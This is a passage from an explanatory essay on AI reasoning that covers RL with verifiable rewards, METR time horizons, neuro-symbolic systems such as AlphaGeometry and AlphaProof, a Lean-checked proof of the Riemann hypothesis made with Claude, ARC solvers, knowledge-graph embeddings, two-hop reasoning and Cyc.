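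The objection about river crossing is much more damaging. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested only solvable versions, the model handled more than 100 pairs. The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty. In Apple's tests, a model that could make 31 correct moves in the five-disk Tower of Hanoi failed a river crossing that needs only 11.

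The *Comment* also reports that models could write a short program that prints the whole solution for 15 disks. The models had evidently learned the procedure, but this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so writing it does not show that they could have derived the procedure themselves. A computer also has to run the program, so the result shows what a network can do with tools.

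After these corrections, Apple's results for large puzzles are worthless for river crossing and show little for the Tower of Hanoi. The failures at around eight disks remain. Reasoning models of early 2025 could describe a simple procedure but could not reliably carry it out for a few hundred steps in their own text, even with plenty of room. The *Comment* dismisses this as a problem with "typing", not reasoning. That seems too generous, since someone who relies on a long argument needs every step to be right. But the failures show that the models are unreliable, which voting or a few lines of code can fix, not that they lack the concept.

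### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks the final answers, for example by comparing them with a known result or running code against tests. A correct answer gets a reward r of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
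3. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that did better than average and lowers it for the others.

A common method weights each attempt by (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. If attempts that include a check of an earlier result succeed more often, the model learns to make such checks more often. But if all eight attempts fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

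Because of this last point, researchers dispute whether such training adds new abilities or makes the model use existing ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues measured how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, trained models did better than their base models, the versions from before this training, but with many attempts the base models overtook them.

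Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and a trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 10% and the trained model 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' chains of thought, and that six training methods gave similar results. They conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current methods of this kind achieve. Distillation did add new patterns of reasoning, but it requires a stronger model whose output the weaker one can train on.

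*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it uses a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could help with problems that the model never solves, because success on easier ones may enable it to solve them.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about single problems, the distinction between selecting and adding abilities is less clear in long tasks. A base model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 2% of the time would complete the task about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the figure to 90% per step, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but for a user, completing the whole task is a new ability. Their finding is more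 relevant to problems that depend on a single idea the base model never has.

### How long a task models can complete

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then tests AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

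probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agents have tools and a harness, so the results describe the whole system rather than the network alone.

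Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few tasks that the model could not solve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces this model's horizon by 40%. Correcting errors in the human times might also lower the horizons of the best models, perhaps by 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons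 above 16 hours.

The steady doublings on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at most other lengths. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

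A bigger concern is that the tasks may not represent real work. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people who set the human times knew little about the wider project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived, and the human sample too small and biased, to infer much from the chart about the automation of real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

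Data from inside AI companies show that agents are improving rapidly at research tasks but still often fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

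These figures provide a rough test of LeCun's premise. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46% on the shorter tasks would then imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. For March, the same calculation predicts 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, but success fell more slowly with length than the formula predicts.

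Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a more sceptical conclusion from the companies' data. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's chart gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate, and extrapolations for newer models are 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap exists because an expert who knows a project works up to ten times faster than METR's outsiders, so the same task counts as shorter. The rest suggests that success on tidy tasks overstates what agents can do in a working laboratory.

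METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may help explain this pattern, since a program can check a sum or run code but cannot easily assess whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

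## Neural networks joined to symbolic search and proof checking

A program that checks a language model's answers during training can also check the model's work on a new problem. In many systems, a neural network proposes steps or whole answers. A symbolic system, which manipulates expressions by explicit rules, searches through the proposals or rejects the wrong ones.

This division of labour suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. A checker also makes an unreliable network useful. If a network finds a correct proof only once in 1,000 attempts, then 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct proof, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 5,000 attempts. The method only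 works where people can state exactly what counts as correct, which is possible in mathematics but not in most of life.

### Kautz's taxonomy

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed the best-known classification of these hybrids in a 2020 lecture, later published as *The Third AI Summer*. It has six types, which researchers call neuro-symbolic:

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| A network turns symbols into other symbols | A translation program |
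| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo's search, which uses a network to evaluate positions |
| A network turns raw data into symbols for a separate reasoner | A program that lists the objects in a picture, then applies logic to the list |
| A symbolic program produces a network's training data | A transformer trained on machine-made integrals |
| The structure of a network encodes symbolic rules | Smolensky's binding by multiplication |
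| A network calls a symbolic program | A language model that runs code |

The first type includes ordinary language models, so we learn little about a system from the label "neuro-symbolic". Whether the network controls the symbolic part or the reverse matters more to the dispute about deep learning. By that measure, AlphaGo is an engineered hybrid, while a language model whose output determines when code runs is a network with tools.

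### AlphaGeometry's loop

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary school students. Trinh, Wu and colleagues described it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). It repeats a short loop:

1. A symbolic engine applies geometric and algebraic rules to the given facts until it can deduce nothing new.
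2. If the statement to prove is among the results, the program stops.
3. Otherwise a language model suggests a construction, such as a new point.
4. The engine adds the construction to the diagram and starts deducing again.

Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot find a proof using only these three points. The network then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = CD and they share AD. They are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

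Choosing a construction is the hard part because there are infinitely many points to choose from. If the network suggests a useless point, this wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

The network learned from computer-generated proofs rather than human ones. A program drew random diagrams, and the engine deduced what it could from each, which produced 100 million theorems with proofs. About nine million of the proofs used a point that the theorem does not mention. The network trained on these examples to suggest such points.

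Trinh and colleagues tested the program on 30 olympiad problems. The engine solved 14 without added constructions, 18 with constructions from hand-written rules, and 25 with constructions from the network. The average gold medallist would solve about 26.

Later work weakened the case that the network was necessary. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined the same kind of engine with an algebraic technique from the 1970s and solved 21 of the 30 problems without a network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports 28, using better hand-written rules for adding points. This approach suits geometry unusually well because a fairly small set of rules covers a large share of the problems, and nobody has a comparable engine for the rest of mathematics.

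### AlphaProof and Lean

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind program, works on other kinds of mathematics by writing proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This is a complete Lean proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The theorem is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The letter h stands for the assumption, h.1 for its first half and h.2 for its second. If someone wrote h.1 before h.2, the kernel would reject the proof, because h.1 proves p in a place that requires a proof of q.

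AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind's game programs did:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements.
2. A second network suggested the next steps of a proof for each statement, while a search explored different sequences of steps and Lean returned what was left to prove.
3. Successful proofs and disproofs became training data for the second network.

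AlphaProof also generates many variations of a very hard problem and trains on them before it returns to the original. Unlike ordinary language models, it can therefore change its weights while working on a test question.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and it took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours in total. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on this result in November 2025, according to a timeline by the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

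By then two language models had done better without a formal system. At the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's markers graded Google's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, also solved five problems.

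These results are hard to reconcile with the view that olympiad-level reasoning needs a symbolic component. By the definitions of "alone" used here, both language models were networks with working text. The results don't show that Lean was unhelpful in 2024, because the networks had also improved since then. Without Lean, people had to read every proof, which is practical for six problems but not for thousands of pages.

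### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it had become the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

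Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

The zeros matter because they determine how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, but checking individual cases cannot prove this.

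According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge built on a method from 1969, which Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier mathematical setting. The method counts N points by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each of the N points counts m times, then

N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

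Calculus shows how often a zero repeats, but that technique does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is a quantity in the argument.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas in the finished proof as constructing objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. A simple example of this conflict is that a nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ cannot be smaller than 2¹⁰⁰. Divisibility plays a role rather like that of repeated zeros in Stepanov's proof.

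Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports, but he credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, in a note quoted by Mint (2026). He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. The proof cannot show who had which idea, so this division of credit rests on the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

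### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no conventional paper. Nobody could read it all, but the claim itself takes only a line or so of Lean, which experts can read. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for full confidence:

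- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the library without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The second and fourth checks would not be enough without the other two. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file. People still have to decide whether that statement correctly expresses the famous problem, because a mistranslated definition could turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

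Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions. A second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

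According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean can check an AI model's work without circularity because AI models are "fuzzy and statistical", whereas Lean's checker applies logical rules literally. Lean has had bugs, but different versions of its checker are unlikely to share the same one. Two of these versions also have formal proofs of their reliability, which assume set theory.

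On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reports that it passed six kernels. Alpöge first claimed that a written version would take over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the actual length was about 60,000 pages.

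### What people still don't understand about the proof

People can be certain that a proof is correct without understanding it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett had earlier checked that a large set of OpenAI's Lean proofs was consistent, and admits that he did not understand any of them.

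Mathematicians soon began writing explanations, usually with the help of AI. Rubinstein's 265-page guide covers only the original hypothesis. It derives the result from one main inequality and two simpler estimates. It proves the estimates but reduces the inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof covers every step, so the gap is only in the explanation.

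A team in Zagreb used its own AI platform to produce what srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* describes as the first account of the whole proof in article form. Root.cz lists two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but adds that no independent person has reviewed them in full. The short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) still lacks one essential arithmetic bound.

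By the end of November, nobody had documented a fundamental error. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further zeta functions, but its Lean code assumes three outside theorems, and people still have to check that the code states them correctly. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

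### What the proof implies about "alone"

The proof is some evidence that a network with working text can contribute new mathematical ideas. That evidence depends largely on Alpöge's account of who did what, and a leading mathematician had chosen the direction. The proof is not evidence about a bare network, because Alpöge and Claude worked together for months and wrote an enormous amount of text.

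The evidence is much stronger for a network with tools. Claude helped to produce a proof far too long for people to check, but readers can trust it because Lean's kernel checked it. The kernel supplied no ideas about prime numbers. It also checks proofs written by people, and a mathematician who released a proof of 17 million lines would have needed it just as much.

Nothing in Alpöge's account resembles AlphaGeometry, whose designers assigned a fixed part of the discovery to a symbolic engine. The proof is therefore weak evidence for such engineered hybrids. It is also limited evidence about AGI, because most work outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean.

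It does count heavily against the sceptics' boldest claims. Walid Saba argues in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that neural networks will never be capable of high-level reasoning, whatever their size or training data. He compares two robots that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One has rules for addition and multiplication, so it can handle any numbers. The other is a neural network that finds the most similar expression in its training data. Saba concludes that networks cannot reason with quantified variables, such as n in "for every number n".

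Saba supports this with a sliding-tile puzzle that GPT-4o and o1 failed. But the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about every zero of a function, and Claude contributed to a proof of it that uses such variables throughout. The small network that learned modular addition also did more than look up similar sums. Saba could still argue that Claude does not understand the proof, but he also predicted failures of reasoning.

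### Symbolic structure in ARC solvers

Symbolic and neural methods can be compared more directly on the ARC puzzles, because both can attempt them. AlexNot, the purely symbolic solver by Case and Danger, looks for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. An evolutionary search changes and combines candidate programs, and hand-written pattern detectors identify promising ones. AlexNot ranks programs higher if they compress the examples well, as DreamCoder does when it builds its library.

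AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far below the best language models, but it costs only $0.000035 per puzzle and takes 30 seconds of processor time. Case and Danger say this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading contest entries of 2025, which had similar scores. However, those entries were tested on private puzzles, while AlexNot's developers could see the public puzzles it was tested on.

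Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural network that won the 2025 contest. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. They conclude that the two methods work better together than either does alone. This is plausible if the methods solve different puzzles, but the leaderboard score and AlexNot's 13.33% come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between the scores does not measure what each method contributed. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

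Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, provide a better test of added structure, because they kept the same language model and removed one part at a time. Their system solves a puzzle in four stages:

1. A program finds the objects in each grid and lists properties such as colour, position and shape.
2. The language model describes the changes using a fixed list of 22 patterns, such as moving an object or filling a hole.
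3. The system keeps descriptions that recur across the examples and pass its checks.
4. The language model receives these as hints and draws several answers, which the system combines by voting on each cell.

| Version | ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles |
|---|---|
| No hints, one answer | 15.0% |
| No hints, voting | 17.5% |
| Hints, one answer | 20.5% |
| Hints and voting | 24.4% |

The hints added 6.9 percentage points when the system also used voting, or about eight of the 120 puzzles. Das and colleagues report that the full system also beat leading language models in a comparison with matched token counts. The best of those models, GPT-5 Pro, scored 18.3%. They caution that their test of the separate parts did not fully equalize computing power, because the hints require extra processing and lengthen the model's input.

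The improvement is worthwhile, but it does not show that symbolic structure was necessary. In the same experiments, a solver with no list of objects or patterns scored 26.6% by having a language model write, test and revise instructions in plain English. Later language models scored above 90% on the semi-private puzzles without symbolic structure. Hints from a fixed list of 22 patterns may well be useless to such models, or even make them perform worse.

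### Marcus, Sutton and the "Bitter Lesson"

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Gary Marcus claims that the success of models with tools vindicates combining neural networks with symbolic systems. He points out that these models did better when they could run code. A code interpreter is a symbolic system that applies operations to variables, an ability he had said neural networks lacked. He thinks AI companies adopted the approach he had recommended for decades while still crediting their progress to scale.

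The best-known argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten systems with built-in human knowledge. Researchers in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision tried to program in what experts knew. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and methods that relied on more computation overtook these expert-based systems.

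The two positions conflict less than this summary suggests. Sutton says two general methods benefit from more computing power, learning and search, and search is often symbolic. AlphaProof combines both. Sutton opposes building in people's knowledge of a particular field, such as the 22 patterns for ARC puzzles. AlphaGeometry's rules of geometry are so far a counterexample to his view, since hand-written rules for adding points later outperformed its original network.

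In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton also criticized today's language models, arguing that they depend on human text and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Marcus presented the interview as a sign that Sutton had come to agree with his criticism of pure language models. But Marcus wants designers to build in more structure, whereas Sutton wants them to build in less.

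Marcus is right that a language model with a code interpreter is a hybrid, but he has not shown that designers must decide how the parts work together. The network learns through training when to write code, what to write and how to use the result. It can write a new program for an unfamiliar problem, while a system with a fixed list of patterns can use only those patterns.

One way to test whether a symbolic component has lasting value is to keep it fixed while the network improves. The ARC hints probably become less useful, because a stronger network can find the patterns itself. Networks also came to solve olympiad mathematics problems without the search that people had built around AlphaProof. A proof checker can become more useful, because stronger networks produce longer arguments that people cannot check. These are only a few cases, and the systems differ in many other ways.

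Some built-in knowledge fits neither position well. Alpöge's proof depends directly on Mathlib, which contains definitions and theorems that people spent years formalizing. This is human knowledge in symbolic form, as Marcus recommends, but nobody built it into Claude's network or told Claude which theorems to use, and Claude could draw on it much as a mathematician uses a library.

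## Knowledge graphs as explicit memory

A knowledge graph stores ordinary facts in a form that programs can search, much as Mathlib stores mathematics. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, kept outside the weights of any neural network. Some critics of deep learning want AI systems to consult knowledge graphs, and others want to use the graphs to train networks to combine facts.

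### Triples, queries and rules

A very small graph might contain four triples:

```
Imagine        performed by    John Lennon
John Lennon    married to      Yoko Ono
Yoko Ono       born in         Tokyo
Tokyo          located in      Japan
```

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two links. A program finds the triple that starts with "Imagine, performed by", takes its object, John Lennon, and then finds the triple that starts with "John Lennon, married to". Rules can also derive facts that nobody entered, for example:

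born in(x, y) and located in(y, z) ⇒ born in(x, z)

If x is Yoko Ono, y is Tokyo and z is Japan, the rule adds the fact that Yoko Ono was born in Japan. It works equally well for a person just added to the graph.

A language model's weights also contain many such facts, but nobody can list them by reading the weights. People can read a triple, attach the document it came from, and correct it without changing any other. Every later query that uses the triple returns the corrected answer. Programs can also look up a triple from either end, so the reversal curse doesn't arise.

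### What is lost when relations become vectors

Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, as Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) note in *RotatE*. Researchers therefore train programs to predict missing triples, and these programs represent items and relations as vectors, known as embeddings. In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, which treats a relation as a step from one point to another. If h, r and t are the vectors for the subject, relation and object of a true triple, training tries to achieve

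h + r ≈ t

Suppose Tokyo is at (1, 2) and Japan at (4, 3). The step for "capital of" is then (3, 1). If Paris is at (2, 5), TransE predicts that Paris is the capital of whatever lies near (5, 6), which should be France.

This method fails for symmetric relations, such as marriage, which always hold in both directions. TransE then requires both h + r = t and t + r = h. Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r = 0 and h = t. John Lennon and Yoko Ono would have the same vector, and TransE would predict the same birthplace for both. Training only has to satisfy the equations approximately, but that doesn't help much, because the average error over the two directions is at least the distance between the spouses' vectors, whatever r is.

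Sun and colleagues' method, RotatE, solves this problem by replacing steps with rotations. It represents each item by a list of complex numbers, which are points in a plane, and a relation turns each point by some angle. For marriage the angle can be 180°, so that one turn leads from Lennon to Ono and a second leads back, and the two can keep different vectors. When relations follow one another, their angles add up, as angles do in the network that learned modular addition.

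*Rot-Pro* (2021) points out that RotatE still cannot infer transitive relations. For example, Tokyo is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, so Tokyo is in Asia. If "located in" is a turn by the angle θ, the two links together make a turn of 2θ, but the direct link from Tokyo to Asia must be θ. Both can hold only if θ is zero or a full turn, which puts all three places at the same point. An explicit rule avoids this because Tokyo and Japan remain separate items whatever rules apply to them. Vectors make it possible to guess missing facts, but their geometry limits which rules can hold without merging different items.

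A method with these limits could still score well on tests. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that almost 81% of the test triples in FB15k, a standard test set, followed from another direct link between the same two items. A method could therefore do well by learning little more than which relations are the reverse of others. These limits apply only to methods that use a single step or rotation per relation. A transformer has many layers and can combine vectors in more complicated ways.

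### Joining two facts in one pass

A language model that writes "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" can use the name to look up a second fact about him. Researchers have tested whether models can also combine two facts without writing down the first.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a random graph of 2,000 items with 20 facts each. The training data contained every fact and the answers to many questions that required combining two facts, but 5% of the facts were never used in these questions. After about 14,000 training steps, the network fit its training data almost perfectly but answered fewer than 10% of new two-fact questions correctly. After about 50 times as much training, it correctly answered nearly all new questions that combined facts from the other 95%. Its accuracy on questions that combined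 facts from the reserved 5% remained at zero even after two million steps.

The researchers found that this happened because the network's lower layers looked up the first fact and its upper layers looked up the second. The network therefore needed two copies of any fact that it might use in either position. Training did not push it to store a fact in the upper layers unless that fact had already served as a second link. A knowledge graph needs only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues suggest designs in which layers share a memory.

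In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first released as *The Two-Hop Curse*), Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. The models could recall each fact, and they answered two-link questions well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse directly, they did no better than chance, although their training had included direct answers to similar questions about 450 other couples. Making Llama store the marriages in lower layers than the birthplaces did not help, so the order in which the layers store the facts cannot be the only obstacle.

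The results were better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Llama also answered about 20% of questions correctly when only one fact was invented. For example, the invented fact might be that a fictitious person's favourite programming language is Scala, when the model had already learned who created Scala. Llama had learned only about 65% of the real facts, so it combined the two facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have. This rate is low, but the correct answers prove that a language model can combine separately learned facts in one pass, since they could not have appeared in any text.

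More recent work suggests that ordinary fine-tuning stores facts in an unsuitable form. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, gives the example of a model that learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It can repeat this, but asked for the head of state of that person's country, it may still name that of the old country. Fine-tuning had changed what the model says about the person's citizenship, but the layers that look up the head of state still received something closer to the old country. When Shi inserted the model's own representation of the new country there, accuracy rose sharply. Shi then changed the training so that it produces this representation:

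| Facts joined without written steps | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model already knew | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New fact, Shi's training | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Other studies improved the results by changing the training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small networks learned to join facts once the data included examples that map each linking item to itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training that lets a transformer reuse the same circuitry for both links. A graph is still more dependable because correcting a triple changes the answer every time, rather than 71% of the time.

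Results for newer models vary widely. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% on a simple two-link question about birth years, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The facts were in the prompt, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. But *Think Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% on chains of five and six links without writing out any steps. The failures of small models therefore don't establish a limit for large ones. They are also evidence only about networks that answer without written steps, since writing down the intermediate answer avoids most of the problem.

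### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the most ambitious attempt to give a machine explicit common sense. Doug Lenat started it in the 1980s, and his company, Cycorp, developed it. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that writing Cyc's tens of millions of statements, most of them rules of thumb, took about 2,000 person-years. The staff studied random sentences and asked what a reader needs to know to understand them. To understand a sentence about a horse entering a barn while "its roof" is wet, for instance, a reader has to know that barns have roofs and horses don't.

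They then made each statement as general as they could. For example, one rule says that two groups of living things share no members unless one group contains the other. This rule saved them from writing roughly a hundred million separate statements, such as "no moose is a mouse."

Cyc began as something close to a knowledge graph, but its developers found triples too limited. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and not one mother. Logic can express the difference by the order of its variables:

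- There is a king x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is a mother x such that x is y's mother.

Cyc's language can express this, as well as statements about what one person believes another person wants, but reasoning in such an expressive language is slow. Cycorp switched off its general theorem prover after more than a million queries in a row timed out, and Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs.

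Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default. From the rules that people love their children and smile when they are happy, Cyc can conclude that a father watching his daughter's first steps is smiling. The argument is strong but not a proof, and users can trace each step to its source. Lenat and Marcus propose that Cyc and language models check each other. A language model's claim is suspicious if no logical argument supports it, and a conclusion by Cyc is suspicious if nobody has ever written anything like it.

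That is a reasonable proposal, but Cyc's record doesn't show that general AI needs such a partner. Cyc can deduce trillions of trillions of facts, but these include how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, so the total is a poor measure of its useful knowledge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. The language model errors that Lenat and Marcus list, such as ChatGPT's failure to say whether Romeo dies in the play, date from 2023 or earlier.

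### Cisco's levels of abstraction

Two employees of Cisco, which sells networking equipment, put a graph at the centre of a design for AGI. Latapie and Kilic (2020), in *A Metamodel and Framework for AGI*, propose a "metamodel", a general scheme for organizing whatever a system knows. It has four levels:

- L0 contains raw data, such as camera images.
- L1 contains objects and the relations between them.
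- L2 contains concepts and reasoning.
- L* contains the system's goals, such as monitoring and repairing itself.

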